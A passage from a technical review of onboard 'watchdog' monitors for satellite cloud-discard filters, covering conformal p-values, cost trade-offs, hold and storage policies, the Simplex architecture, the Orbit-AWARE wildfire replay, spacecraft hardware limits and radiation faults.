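where w_new is the weight of the new image. An image exactly at the old threshold now has a p of about 17%, so the threshold has to rise until only 5% of the weight lies above it.

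Marchante Arjona, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2025) at DLR studied this method in *Onboard Conformal Prediction for Domain Shift in Earth Observation*, for satellite models facing noise, compression and changing environments, with weights estimated from the data. Estimating the weights is the hard part. A common approach is to train a classifier to tell calibration images from new ones and convert its output into weights. But *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that reliable weights are infeasible for inputs with very many dimensions. Images also have very many dimensions, so a satellite would do better to base its weights on a few quantities such as latitude, season and the height of the sun.

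More dangerously for a watchdog, a heavily weighted image can become impossible to flag because its own weight counts towards p, as *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* shows (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026). If the calibration set had contained only two mountain discards instead of 100, each would have a weight of 250. The lowest possible p for a new mountain image would then be 250/1,250, or 20%, and no score could bring it down to 5%. An image unlike anything in the calibration set has no finite weight, and p approaches 1 as the weight grows, so the formula would let the satellite delete the kind of image the watchdog is meant to protect.

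Hennhöfer and Preisach examine two fixes. The first randomises p between zero and its minimum. In the example, this would flag even the most extreme mountain image only a quarter of the time. The second, their own, fits a smooth curve to the weighted scores, which removes the minimum but gives up the exact guarantee. For a discard watchdog, a simpler safeguard is to flag any image whose place and season have too few calibration examples, without calculating p.

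Weights learned from flight images can also hide a real problem. If the filter has begun to discard snowfields, the new batch will contain many of them, and a classifier will indicate that snow has become common. Calibration images that resemble snow then get more weight, so the watchdog treats high scores on snow as normal. The team should therefore estimate weights from discards that people have checked, or from expected changes in orbit and season.

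The p-values can also provide an alarm for the calibration as a whole. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running total that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/√p after each image. A p of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, a p of 1 halves it, and three values of 0.01 in a row raise it from 1 to 125. If each p-value is valid given the earlier ones, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Neighbouring tiles would break that condition. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines such totals with weights to adapt to mild changes and raise an alarm when the inputs shift too far or the correct answers change. Detecting a change in the correct answers requires labels, so only the part that monitors inputs could run on discards nobody has checked.

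### An example with 6,000 discards

Suppose a satellite makes 6,000 discard decisions, 5,700 on familiar images and 300 on unfamiliar ones. The decision is wrong for 1% of the familiar images and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, which gives 57 + 90 = 147 wrongful discards. The watchdog flags 5% of the familiar images and 80% of the unfamiliar ones, and within each group it is no more likely to flag a wrongful discard than a correct one.

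| | Discards | Wrongful | Held | Wrongful discards saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5,700 | 57 | 285 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar | 300 | 90 | 240 | 72 |
| Total | 6,000 | 147 | 525 | 75 |

Holding 525 images at random would save about 13 of the 147 good ones (147 × 525/6,000). The watchdog saves 75, nearly six times as many, but it also holds 450 images that are not worth keeping, and 72 good ones are still lost.

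Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. With a hold costing 1 and a lost image costing 20, the total can be compared across several thresholds. The detection rates in the second and fourth rows are also invented:

| Familiar images flagged | Unfamiliar images flagged | Held | Saved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 2,940 |
| 1% | 60% | 237 | 55 | 2,086 |
| 5% | 80% | 525 | 75 | 1,968 |
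| 10% | 90% | 840 | 87 | 2,046 |
| Random holds | | 525 | 13 | 3,208 |

The 5% setting is best here, but that depends on these detection rates and on how many holds a lost image is worth. If a lost image were worth 50 holds, the 10% setting would be better. Holding discards at random is worse than having no watchdog, because only 2.5% of all discards are wrongful and holding is worthwhile only above 5%. Flagging familiar images is a net loss for the same reason, because 285 holds save about three images, worth 57 holds. The 240 flags on unfamiliar images save 72 images, worth 1,440 holds, which more than makes up for that loss.

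The assumption about errors within each group may be too optimistic. The unfamiliar images that the filter mistakes for cloud are probably the ones that look most like cloud, and a watchdog may give those the lowest scores. If it still flagged 240 unfamiliar images but these included only half of the 90 wrongly discarded ones, it would save about 48 images instead of 75, and the total cost would rise to 2,508. That is still lower than with no watchdog, but more than half of the benefit would be lost, even though the number of flags and both detection rates would be unchanged.

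## Handing the decision to the mission system

The watchdog only flags images, so the mission system has to stop the deletion, store the flagged image and decide what to do with it before storage space runs out. In the example with 6,000 discard decisions, the watchdog would flag 525 images, and only 75 of them would be worth keeping.

The primary model should request a deletion instead of carrying it out. The storage software deletes the image only after the watchdog has returned a score below the threshold. If deletion and scoring ran in parallel, a slow watchdog could flag an image that had already been deleted.

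### What a flag contains

A flag can be a short record. Here is one for the Aral Sea image that CloudScout wrongly discarded. Only the discard call and its probability are real:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Image identifier | Capture 20417, tile 6, with time and position | Locates the file and the value of the place it shows |
| Discard call and confidence | "Cloudy", 99% | Lets people compare the call with the image later |
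| Score and threshold | 4.0, threshold 3.06 | Ranks held images when space is short |
| Reason | No confirmed discards from this region in this month | Helps the mission system choose a response |
| Versions | Primary model 3, watchdog 2, calibration 5 | Links the score to the software that produced it |
| Expiry time | Five days after capture | Stops unanswered flags from filling the storage |

At 200 bytes each, 525 flags take up about 105 kilobytes, less than 1% of what a CubeSat can send in one S-band pass. The ground team can therefore receive every flag even when it can't receive the images.

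*SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) describes a system that already produces much of this record. In it, a software agent calls an object detector on satellite-type hardware and returns image metadata, detections, confidence scores, and positions in the image and on the map. When one of two requested images was missing, the response counted one success and one failure and kept an error message for the failed image. A watchdog also needs to separate failures from valid results, because if its software recorded an unreadable image as a score of zero, the satellite would treat the image as perfectly familiar and delete it.

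The record should include the detection model's confidence, but the mission system shouldn't let high confidence overrule the watchdog's flag. *TrustAgent-RFF* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that recognise radio transmitters by small imperfections in their signals. When the receiver, distance or day changed, the networks still gave many answers with at least 90% confidence. On three of the five datasets, 45% to 84% of those confident answers were wrong.

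Like a watchdog, their own system sits behind the unchanged classifier. It outputs the classifier's answer, a trust score, a decision to accept, reject or defer, the evidence, and a history of the checks it ran. One check can identify the signal statistic that deviates most from the training data, but the researchers warn against treating this as a verified physical cause. The same caution applies to the reason given with a satellite's flag. "Unusual brightness" means the brightness measurement was out of range, but it doesn't establish that the scene contains snow.

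The version numbers matter because scores from different watchdog versions may not be comparable. They also help when the mission uploads a new primary model while images are on hold. The mission system can find the held images that the old model judged and run the new model on them, which may settle some cases without help from the ground.

### The possible responses

Holding the image comes first, because most of the other responses need the file to still exist. The costs below assume an image of 50 megabytes:

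| Response | Main cost | Can the mission still change its mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the full image | 50 MB of storage | Yes, until the hold expires |
| Send a thumbnail | About 0.2 MB of downlink | Yes, if the full image stays on hold |
| Lower the priority | Storage until its turn comes | Yes, unless its turn never comes |
| Run a heavier model | Energy and computing time | Not if its answer triggers a deletion |
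| Take another image | Pointing time and observations missed elsewhere | Yes, if the first image stays on hold |
| Ask the ground | Storage during the wait, and people's time | Yes, while the image stays on hold |

Thumbnails are most useful when the radio is slow. Four S-band passes a day carry about 77 megabytes, so sending all 525 held images in full would take about 340 days. Shrinking each image to a sixteenth of its width and height makes it 256 times smaller, so the whole set takes less than a day and a half. People can look through the thumbnails and request the few full images they want. The SpIRIT team used small previews this way to label doubtful cloud images. But thumbnails lose fine detail. A camera with 4.75-metre pixels would produce thumbnail pixels 76 metres wide, which might be enough to recognise an ice sheet but would hide most ships.

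Lowering an image's priority avoids explicitly deleting it. *EARTHSIGHT* (Erol, Lee and Mahajan, 2025) describes a system that discards nothing and changes only the order in which satellites send images. Images that the onboard filters reject go into a separate level just above the lowest of five priorities, in case the filters were wrong. In simulations, the system cut the 90th-percentile delivery time from 51 to 21 minutes. That result measures speed, so it doesn't show how many wrongly rejected images the extra level would save.

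The system's ground software also simulates future passes to forecast the lowest priority at which data will reach the ground. A mission system could use such a forecast to check whether lowering an image's priority would differ from deleting it. If nothing at the lowered priority will reach the ground for two weeks and the hold expires in five days, the satellite will delete the image anyway.

A larger model could resolve some flagged cases on board. The satellite YAM-9 has run Gemma 3, a Google DeepMind model that processes images and text. According to ScienceAlert's *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*, the system sorted 7,960 images into types such as beaches and farmland with 88.2% accuracy in a ground test, but it had made only two live captures in orbit. Neither test shows whether it can distinguish snow from cloud.

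Suppose, though, that a heavier model were right about 88% of both the worthless and the good flagged images. It would clear 396 of the 450 worthless images for deletion, along with 9 of the 75 good ones. Only 120 images would stay on hold, and about 2% of the deletions would be wrong, which is within the 5% limit. However, one network has already misclassified the good images in this group. If the heavier model also mistook ice for cloud and cleared 40 of them, 9% of its deletions would be wrong. If losing one good image is as bad as holding 20 images, then holding everything would be better once the heavier model wrongly cleared 21 or more. Until a team has measured how many good images the heavier model wrongly clears, it can use the model to rank held images but not to delete them.

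Taking another image is hard because a satellite 500 kilometres up passes over about 7.5 kilometres of ground each second. If it needed a minute to score the first image and turn, it would have to look back at an angle of about 40°. The slanted view could help distinguish cloud from snow, because a cloud five kilometres up would appear to shift by four or five kilometres against the ground while snow would stay in place. But the new image could also fall outside the trusted region. CogniSAT-6 is a CubeSat that looks ahead for clouds. When engineers tilted its camera by 50°, its wavelength bands no longer lined up, so the engineers switched to a classifier that used a single band.

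The remaining option is to refer the decision to the ground. *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes doing this selectively. The satellite runs one check before its model analyses an image and another afterwards, and it sends the raw image to the ground when confidence in the onboard answer is too low. On a slow link, a watchdog would need to send a thumbnail instead of the raw image.

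People can make such choices under a deadline. NASA's Magnetospheric Multiscale (MMS) mission, four spacecraft that study the space around Earth, has 73 volunteers who take weeklong shifts selecting data. Solar Daily reports that the volunteer on duty has 24 hours to choose from 84 hours of observations, and the spacecraft overwrite the rest. Checking 525 thumbnails at ten seconds each would take about an hour and a half, so the workload for a cloud filter looks manageable. Waiting for a ground contact and a reply would probably take longer than the checking.

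### Why the watchdog should not decide

The watchdog doesn't have enough information to choose among these responses. Its score depends on the image and the confirmed discards, while the right response also depends on free storage, the next ground contact and the value of the place. In the earlier examples, a score of 4.0 meant an 11.9% chance of a wrongful discard, which is above the 5% limit for a typical image but below the 25% limit for open ocean.

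A flag is also weak evidence about what the image contains. Of the 525 flagged images, 450 were correct discards. A watchdog that replaced "cloudy" with "clear" whenever it raised a flag would therefore be wrong six times out of seven.

Allowing the watchdog only to delay deletions limits the damage from its own failures. If it could order deletions, it would be a second unproven model that could destroy data, and the team would need another watchdog to check it. When it can only delay them, its mistakes just waste space until storage is full. At 6,000 discards a week, a faulty watchdog that flagged everything would fill a 20-gigabyte buffer in about eleven hours, and each further false alarm could then displace an image worth keeping.

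The radio system also separates evidence from decisions. A language model chooses which check to run next, but it can't change the classifier's answer or calculate the trust score. Fixed rules decide whether to accept, reject or defer. Existing spacecraft software makes a similar separation practical. A draft revision of the packet standard from ECSS, Europe's space-standards body, lists monitoring, event reporting, storage and event-triggered action as separate services (ECSS, 2024). A mission could report the flag as an event and attach a response to it without giving the watchdog direct control over storage.

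### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers use a similar arrangement called the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026) traces it to work by Sha in 2001 and notes its later use in flight control and spacecraft autonomy. A complex component that nobody has fully verified normally runs the system. A monitor checks whether the system is nearing the edge of its safe range, and if it is, control switches to a simpler, verified component.

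The goal is to limit what the complex component may do without having to prove that it always works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the learned component as keeping its authority only while the conditions supporting its safe behaviour hold. The trusted region is the equivalent condition for a discard call. The other parts correspond as follows:

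| Simplex architecture | Discard watchdog |
|---|---|
| Complex controller | Primary model |
| Monitor | Watchdog |
| Switch | Mission system |
| Trusted fallback | Keep the image |
| States from which the fallback can recover | Free space for held images |

The last row comes from experiments by Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They applied the pattern to a rover and to a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. For the pendulum, they worked out the states from which the simple controller could still rebalance it. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the pendulum leaves those states, because afterwards that controller will probably fail too. Similarly, a mission system has to act while there is still room in storage, because even a perfectly accurate flag doesn't help if the image can't be stored.

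Neither experiment tested an OOD detector as the monitor. One monitor used the pendulum's physical state, and the rover's used limits such as speed and distance from obstacles. Nesti and colleagues left OOD detection to future work. Their results support the switching arrangement, but they don't show that an unfamiliarity score is good enough to control the switch.

Keeping an image has an advantage over most fallbacks because it requires no recognition, so it can't repeat the detector's mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends the pattern from control to perception, points out that redundant components can share faults, particularly when they are learned. A backup cloud detector, for example, could mistake ice for cloud just as the first one did.

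A Simplex system also needs a rule for returning control to the primary model. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that switches back when the system is safe and stable. This is simple for a single flagged image, because the primary model makes the next discard call as usual. It is harder if the mission system suspends all discards during a long run of flags. Suppose 9% of discards are normally flagged. With a single limit of 15%, discards could stop and restart repeatedly as the share hovered around it. Using two limits avoids this, such as suspending discards above 30% and resuming them below 12%. But a falling share of flags shows only that the images look familiar again. If the model itself has become unreliable, the mission needs evidence from checked images before it restores control.

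The comparison is also limited because a pendulum's simple controller can run as long as it has power, but a satellite can keep every doubtful image only until its storage is full.

### When storage runs out

The 525 held images need 525 × 50 megabytes, or about 26 gigabytes. A 20-gigabyte buffer takes 400 of them, so the mission needs an overflow rule for the other 125. The choice of rule makes a large difference to the 75 good images:

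| Overflow rule | Good images kept |
|---|---|
| Refuse new images once the buffer is full | About 57 |
| Overwrite the oldest images | About 57 |
| Delete the images with the lowest estimated risk | Up to about 74 |

The first two rules lose 125 images regardless of their content. If good images arrive evenly, about 57 of the 75 survive (400/525). The third rule does better because the 285 flags on familiar images include only about three good ones. If the watchdog scored every unfamiliar image above every familiar one, all 125 deletions would come from the familiar group and remove about one good image. Real scores would overlap, so the third rule would keep between 57 and 74 good images.

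Ranking by risk can still fail if a faulty sensor produces hundreds of blank frames with the highest scores, which would push out everything else. The mission could limit the frames kept for any one reason to half the buffer, so that a single fault can't fill it. If some images are more valuable than others, the rule should rank them by the chance of a wrongful discard multiplied by the value lost. MMS similarly combines ranking and protection by preventing new data from overwriting its selected segments while leaving lower-ranked ones unprotected.

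The satellite could also compress some images. If it halved the file sizes of the 250 lowest-risk images, the full set would take up 275 × 50 + 250 × 25 = 20,000 megabytes and just fit. Some of the compressed images might be too degraded for scientific measurements, but people could still use them to check whether the discard decisions were right.

The size of the buffer also limits how long each hold can last. On average,

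storage needed = flags per day × days held × image size

If the 6,000 discards came from one week, the watchdog would raise 75 flags a day. Holding each image for five days would take 75 × 5 × 50 = 18,750 megabytes, which fits in the buffer, while six days would take 22,500 and overflow it. A five-day expiry works on average, provided the ground team can reply within that time. If a run of snowy scenes raised the rate to 200 flags a day, the buffer would fill in two days. The watchdog can't predict such runs, so it should only suggest an expiry time and let the mission system change it.

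The mission system also has to decide what to do when a hold expires. If it deletes images that nobody has looked at, the hold has only postponed the loss. Sending a thumbnail before deleting an image at least lets people count some of the mistakes.

### How Orbit-AWARE protects images and restores control

A single flag concerns one image, but a long run of them may mean that the mission should stop relying on the model altogether. Orbit-AWARE, the system that Geng and colleagues designed against self-blinding loops, can limit the model's control over images and restore it after tests. The design has three parts, which they call planes:

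- The Data Plane runs the model on every image, ranks the results, and handles storage, compression and transmission. It also watches for changes in the model's features and outputs and in the mix of images waiting to go down. A protected buffer keeps some images chosen without using the model's scores.
- The Cognitive Plane starts up when the monitoring raises an alarm. A software agent compares the event with earlier ones, looks for a cause such as a sensor fault, and proposes changes or asks the ground for evidence.
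- The Trust Plane applies fixed rules to each proposal. It decides which model may control what the satellite keeps, and it stores the earlier version in case the new one fails.

An alarm is raised when several signals together suggest that the model's ranking may be unreliable. Before anyone has established that the model is failing, the satellite immediately starts keeping more images chosen without it and protecting some that look new or conflict with the model's results. These measures are reversible, and the mission sets limits in advance on how long they last and what resources they use. A watchdog's hold works the same way on a smaller scale.

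Restoring control takes much stronger evidence. People on the ground label the images they receive, train a candidate model and sign it digitally. On the satellite, the Trust Plane checks the signature and tests the candidate without giving it full control. It can request more evidence, reject the candidate, or accept it and expand its role in stages.

### The wildfire replay

Geng and colleagues tested the design on the California wildfire replay, in which 577 images, 130 of them critical, competed for 58 places. They combined delivery and model improvement into a utility score:

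utility = 60 × D/58 + 40 × (A_new − A_old)/(1 − A_old)

D is the number of critical images delivered. A_old and A_new are the AUROC of the original model and of the model in use at the end, measured on a separate audit. If the model gets worse, the second term is zero. For Orbit-AWARE, the terms are 60 × 40/58 = 41.4 and 40 × (0.696 − 0.631)/(1 − 0.631) = 7.0. The last column below comes from subtracting the delivery points from each published total:

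| Policy | Critical images delivered | Utility | Points from delivery | Points from model improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with access to the labels | 54 | 57.5 | 55.9 | 1.6 |
| Orbit-AWARE | 40 | 48.4 | 41.4 | 7.0 |
| Rule-based loop | 35 | 44.7 | 36.2 | 8.5 |
| Fixed random exploration | 28 | 33.7 | 29.0 | 4.8 |
| Unchanged filter | 32 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 0 |

Orbit-AWARE delivered five more critical images than the rule-based loop, an increase of 14%. But the rule-based loop earned more points for improving its model, which implies a final AUROC of about 0.71 against Orbit-AWARE's 0.696. Delivery has a 60% weight in the overall score. If that weight fell below about 30%, the rule-based loop would score higher overall.

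Five images is also a small margin, because two independent selections of 58 images with these success rates would typically differ by about that much by chance. The two policies worked on the same images and probably chose many of the same ones, so the real uncertainty may be smaller. But the paper reports no repeated runs or error ranges, and all the images came from one fire.

The order of the images favours early action. Geng and colleagues used the correct labels to put the critical images with the highest scores first and the noncritical images with the highest scores last. Over the 18 time windows, the average score of critical images fell from 0.9995 to 0.4042, while that of noncritical images rose from 0.1175 to 0.9998. The online policies had no access to the labels, but the model's scores got steadily worse. A cloud filter that passes from sea to ice and back within a few minutes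 would give a monitor a less regular pattern to detect.

Orbit-AWARE began protecting images in window 3, while the rule-based loop responded in window 17. That loop included a fixed delay, so it had only the last two windows to change anything. A simple rule without the delay might have closed much of the gap. Starting the same protective measures on a timer in window 3 would help separate the monitor's contribution from that of the response. Without such a run, the 40 images can be credited only to the whole system, not to its monitor.

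The replay offers even less evidence about the return of control. The Trust Plane accepted a new model only after the satellite had used all 58 places, so the new model didn't choose any of the delivered images. Its AUROC on those images was 0.033 lower than the original model's, but it passed because the rule allowed a drop of up to 0.05. The candidate rejected after 48 images had a larger drop, even though it too beat the original model on the separate audit. Those 48 images included only 15 noncritical ones, too few for a precise AUROC, and they were unrepresentative because the satellite had selected them largely for their apparent importance. A mission that tests a new discard model only on images chosen this way could reject an improvement or accept a worse model, which is one reason to keep a random sample of the images that would otherwise be discarded.

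Fixed exploration, which reserved part of each window for images chosen at random instead of by the model, delivered four fewer critical images than the unchanged filter. Only 23% of the images were critical, so most of the random choices were noncritical. The replay measured only which images the satellite sent, because the satellite never had to delete one to make room for another.

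## Running on spacecraft hardware and failing independently

A watchdog has to return a score before the satellite deletes the image, and it has to avoid making the same mistakes as the primary model. Reusing the primary model's calculations reduces the compute needed for scoring but makes shared mistakes more likely.

### Memory, power and time

According to Capogrosso and Magno, the onboard computers of small CubeSats often have only 16 to 64 megabytes of working memory and 2 to 8 watts of power on average. Larger satellites can carry much more. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) describes a fire detector for nine satellites that each carry an Nvidia Jetson computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. In *A TinyML-enabled approach to embed Machine Learning in Avionics Control Systems*, Iqbal tested an OOD detector on an Arduino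 board with only 256 kilobytes.

| Processor | Used in orbit? | Memory | Power or energy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2, running CloudScout | Yes | 2.1 MB for the model | 1.8 W | 325 ms per 512 × 512 tile |
| Jetson Xavier NX, running the smallest fire model | Yes | 8 GB in total, 0.52 MB for the model | 10 W mode | 65 ms for eight 224 × 224 tiles |
| STM32N6 microcontroller | No, bench test | 4.2 MB in total | 0.7–6.5 mJ per image | 3–30 ms per image of up to 224 × 224 |

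Processing time is rarely the tightest limit for a cloud filter. A satellite that passes over 7.5 kilometres of ground each second takes four seconds to cross a 30-kilometre tile. CloudScout takes 325 milliseconds per tile, so it could process 12 side-by-side tiles in that time. A watchdog that took equally long and ran on every tile would reduce that number to six.

### The cost of each design

Suppose the watchdog reads 512 activations from the primary model and stores each number in four bytes:

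| Design | Stored data | Multiplications per discard |
|---|---|---|
| Variances only | 2 KB, plus 2 KB for the averages | About 1,000 |
| Full covariance matrix | 1 MB | About 260,000 |
| 10,000 stored neighbours | 20 MB | About 5 million |
| First layer of a separate image network | 2 KB of weights, 17 MB of working memory | About 113 million |

The last row assumes 16 filters, each three pixels wide, applied to a full CloudScout tile. Most of the memory holds the layer's output, and engineers can reduce it by shrinking the image first or processing it in strips. The watchdog can also use the primary model's working memory once that model has finished.

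Searching 10,000 neighbours takes about one-sixtieth as many multiplications as a full pass of MobileNetV2, the small image classifier tested in *Adaptive AI* (2026), which takes about 310 million. But the 20-megabyte library would not fit in the smallest CubeSat computers, and it would use nearly a third of a 64-megabyte one. Storing only 1,000 neighbours reduces the library to 2 megabytes but risks leaving out rare but legitimate scenes.

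Storing only the variances saves far more memory but loses the correlations between activations. In the earlier example of two activations with a correlation of 0.9, the unusual combination (1, −1) would score 2 instead of 20, the same as the ordinary (1, 1). Using a megabyte to keep the correlations is reasonable on most of these computers, though it would take up a quarter of the STM32N6's memory.

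Running the watchdog only on discard decisions saves the most computation when the watchdog is a separate network. If that network needs as much computation as CloudScout and a third of images are discarded, it increases average computation by a third instead of doubling it. The processor must still be able to run both networks on every image during long cloudy stretches, when every image is discarded. The saving hardly matters for a watchdog that reuses activations, because each score takes so little computation.

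### Early exits

An early-exit network can stop before its last layer. *MOOD* (Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021) uses this design for OOD detection, placing classifiers at several depths and calculating an energy score at each. Simple unfamiliar images can be detected in the early layers, while complex ones need deeper layers. On ten benchmark datasets, the method cut computation by up to 71% while its detection performance remained competitive with other methods.

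A discard watchdog would save much less computation because it runs after the primary model has completed a full pass to produce the discard call. To benefit from early exits, the satellite would have to check every image during that pass and keep the unfamiliar ones without finishing the classification. Suppose 5% of images are unfamiliar, the early check catches 80% of them, and each catch saves 71% of a pass. The total saving is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.71, or 2.8%, before subtracting the computation used by the extra checks. Early exits make more sense inside a separate watchdog network.

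Iqbal's detector puts a small logistic classifier after each layer of a four-layer network. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar images, it needed 79 million operations per image and had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 105 million and 0.897 for softmax confidence. These results are hard to apply to a satellite. The method changes the primary model by replacing its final layer. A laptop calculated each image's complexity in advance and sent it to the Arduino. The images were only 32 pixels wide, while a CloudScout tile would not fit in the board's memory even at one byte per value. Most importantly, the detector was trained on images from the unfamiliar collections, which a mission can't do for scenes nobody has foreseen.

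It is also unclear which layer should make the decision. *When Less Compute Is More* (2026) found that the best exit for detecting outliers varied widely between datasets. Using the correct labels to choose the exit improved average performance by 5% to 7% over the final layer, but those tests used tabular data, not images.

Other early-exit networks stop processing an input once they are confident. In *Adaptive AI*, this cut the average number of operations by 41% and accuracy by about one percentage point. This would be risky in a discard filter, because confident mistakes like the one on the Aral Sea image would get the least processing.

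### Rounding to 8 bits

Many small AI chips work fastest with 8-bit integers. Engineers convert each activation r to an integer q between −128 and 127 with

r = S × (q − Z)

where S is the size of one step and Z is the integer that represents zero. They choose S and Z by running typical images through the network and recording the range of each set of values.

If an activation ranges from 0 to 10 on those images, each step is 10/255, or about 0.04, and rounding changes the value by at most 0.02. But if an unfamiliar image raises the activation to 50, the chip records it as 10. If the activation has a mean of 4 and a variance of 4, the true value would add (50 − 4)²/4 = 529 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, but the recorded value adds only (10 − 4)²/4 = 9. Capping values at 10 can therefore remove the strongest evidence that an image is unfamiliar while hardly affecting accuracy on familiar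 ones. A wider range would prevent this but make the steps coarser. The watchdog could also count how many activations have reached their limit and use that count as a second score.

The published tests show smaller effects. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) reports a slight loss when its detector went from 32 bits to 8, possibly because the integers were converted back to calculate the score. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) found that 16 bits largely preserved detection in a language model but 8 bits weakened it. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that the effect on models that combine images and text depended on the model and the rounding method. None of these tests involved a discard filter, so a mission should set its threshold from calibration scores calculated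 by the rounded program on the flight chip.

### Shared blind spots

An image is lost when the primary model wrongly discards it and the watchdog raises no flag. The chance of this is

P(loss) = P(wrongful discard) × P(watchdog silent, given a wrongful discard)

Suppose the primary model wrongly discards 2% of all images. If the watchdog misses 20% of these errors, the spacecraft loses 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4% of all images. If the watchdog fails on many of the same images as the model and misses 70% of the errors, the loss rises to 1.4%, or 140 out of 10,000 images instead of 40.

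The two watchdogs could have the same AUROC on a general test of unfamiliar images, but the important measure is how often each fails to flag the model's own mistakes. People can measure this only by running both watchdogs on labelled images and examining the wrongful discards. CloudScout's ground test contained about 430 wrongful discards, enough to estimate the share a watchdog misses to within about four percentage points. With only 20 wrongful discards, 14 misses would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 46% to 88%.

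A watchdog that reuses the detection model's activations can share its blind spots. If the detection model responds to ice and cloud in the same way, the watchdog can't separate them, although activations from an earlier layer may still differ. A separate network doesn't depend on those activations, but it can have the same blind spot if it learned from the same images or uses the same three wavelength bands.

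Running several copies of one model doesn't help either. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) notes that replicated systems remain vulnerable to common failures, so a majority vote among identical networks would not catch a mistake they all make.

A check that uses different information is more promising. The count of confirmed discards by region and month, for example, doesn't depend on how the network processes the image. Suppose an activation score misses 70% of wrongful discards and the region check misses 50%. If their misses are independent, 35% of wrongful discards get past both checks, and the satellite loses 0.7% of all images. If their misses overlap as much as possible, 50% get past both, and it loses 1%. Either is better than the 1.4% lost with the activation score alone. However, if each check flags 5% of familiar discards, the two together could flag up to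 10%. The benefit also needs testing, since geographic signals did not improve SHRUG-FM's burn-scar results.

### Radiation faults

Radiation can make a model fail even on familiar images. A charged particle can flip a stored bit, and a flipped bit in a network's weights affects how the model processes every later image until the software reloads the weights. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, note that the commercial memory in small satellites typically has no error correction.

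In *Machine Learning in Space*, Lange, Fontana and colleagues (2024) simulated such faults in cloud detectors. They trained three copies of U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, and tested them on 50 satellite images. The undamaged networks averaged 91% accuracy. The researchers then flipped randomly chosen bits, one at a time, in each of the 44 layers, 19,800 flips in total.

Most flips had a negligible effect. The result depended on which part of a number they hit:

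- Flips in the exponent, which sets a number's magnitude, did the most damage, especially in the first and last layers. One such flip turned a weight of about 12.4 into 53 billion.
- Flips in the sign did less damage, mainly in the first layers.
- Flips in the remaining digits sometimes even improved the results.

The team also damaged the images. Isolated bright pixels had a mild effect, while streaks and dark current, a fixed pattern of false signal from the sensor, reduced performance more as they grew stronger. The team simulated all of these faults and measured errors per pixel, so the results don't give a rate of wrongful discards. They suggest that a single random flip usually leaves a cloud detector usable.

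Eight-bit weights have no exponent, so a bit flip can't turn 12 into 53 billion, but Ma and Bloom explain that each remaining bit matters more. They also note that limiting extreme values inside a network, a common protection, suits classifiers better than models that output a quantity. Because a watchdog's score is a quantity, this limit could protect the primary model's "cloudy" decision while distorting the score used to check it.

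Whether a watchdog can detect a fault depends on where the fault occurs:

| Fault | Score based on the image | Score based on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks or dark current in the camera | May rise | May rise |
| Flipped weight in an early layer of the primary model | Unchanged | May rise |
| Flipped weight after the layer the watchdog reads | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Flipped bit in the watchdog's stored data | May be wrong for every image | May be wrong for every image |
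| Crash of a shared processor | None | None |

Separate upsets are unlikely to hit both modules at the same moment. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) estimates that the chance of more than one upset during a single pass through the AI chip it studies is negligible. But damage to stored weights can build up over weeks, and one fault in a shared processor can affect both modules at once.

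Checksums can reveal changes in the stored weights of either module. The satellite can also run a few stored test images every orbit and compare the results with known answers. At least one image should be one that a working watchdog would flag, because otherwise a watchdog that has failed silently looks the same as one that has received only familiar scenes.

### When the watchdog stops answering

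On the CSES-02 satellite, a hardware watchdog timer restarts the microcontroller if the software doesn't reset the timer regularly, according to *Control and read-out of the HEPD-02 tracking system onboard CSES-02 satellite* (2025). Other logic can stay stuck even after its memory is repaired, so it reports error flags to a supervising computer that can reset it.

But many faults don't freeze anything. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) simulated faults in an AI chip meant for satellites and found that those in the unprotected controller mostly produced wrong results instead of hangs. A timer would miss these, so the known-answer tests are also needed.

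If no valid score arrives in time, the mission system should hold the image. A damaged calculation can return "not a number", and in standard computer arithmetic, any test of whether that value is above, equal to or below a threshold comes out false. A program that holds an image only if its score is above the threshold would therefore delete the image, while one that deletes an image only if its score is at or below the threshold would keep it.

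A brief failure has little effect because, at 6,000 discards a week, a one-minute restart adds less than one held image on average. A permanent failure has the same effect as flagging every discard, so the buffer could fill before anyone on the ground responded. The mission therefore needs a second fallback, such as allowing deletions only in places and seasons with many confirmed discards, keeping thumbnails of everything else, or taking fewer images. The region and month check can run on the main computer, so it may still work if the AI chip fails.

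### Manipulated inputs

A person could deliberately alter a scene or a sensor stream so that the primary model discards an image and the watchdog does not flag the discard. Tests with random faults, like those radiation causes, give little reassurance about such attacks. Lange and colleagues note that random bright pixels did much less harm than the single-pixel changes that security researchers deliberately choose.

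If both modules depend on the same image, one misleading image can make both fail. Digital signatures can show that the data came from the camera and that nobody changed them afterwards, but they can't show whether someone arranged the scene to be misleading.

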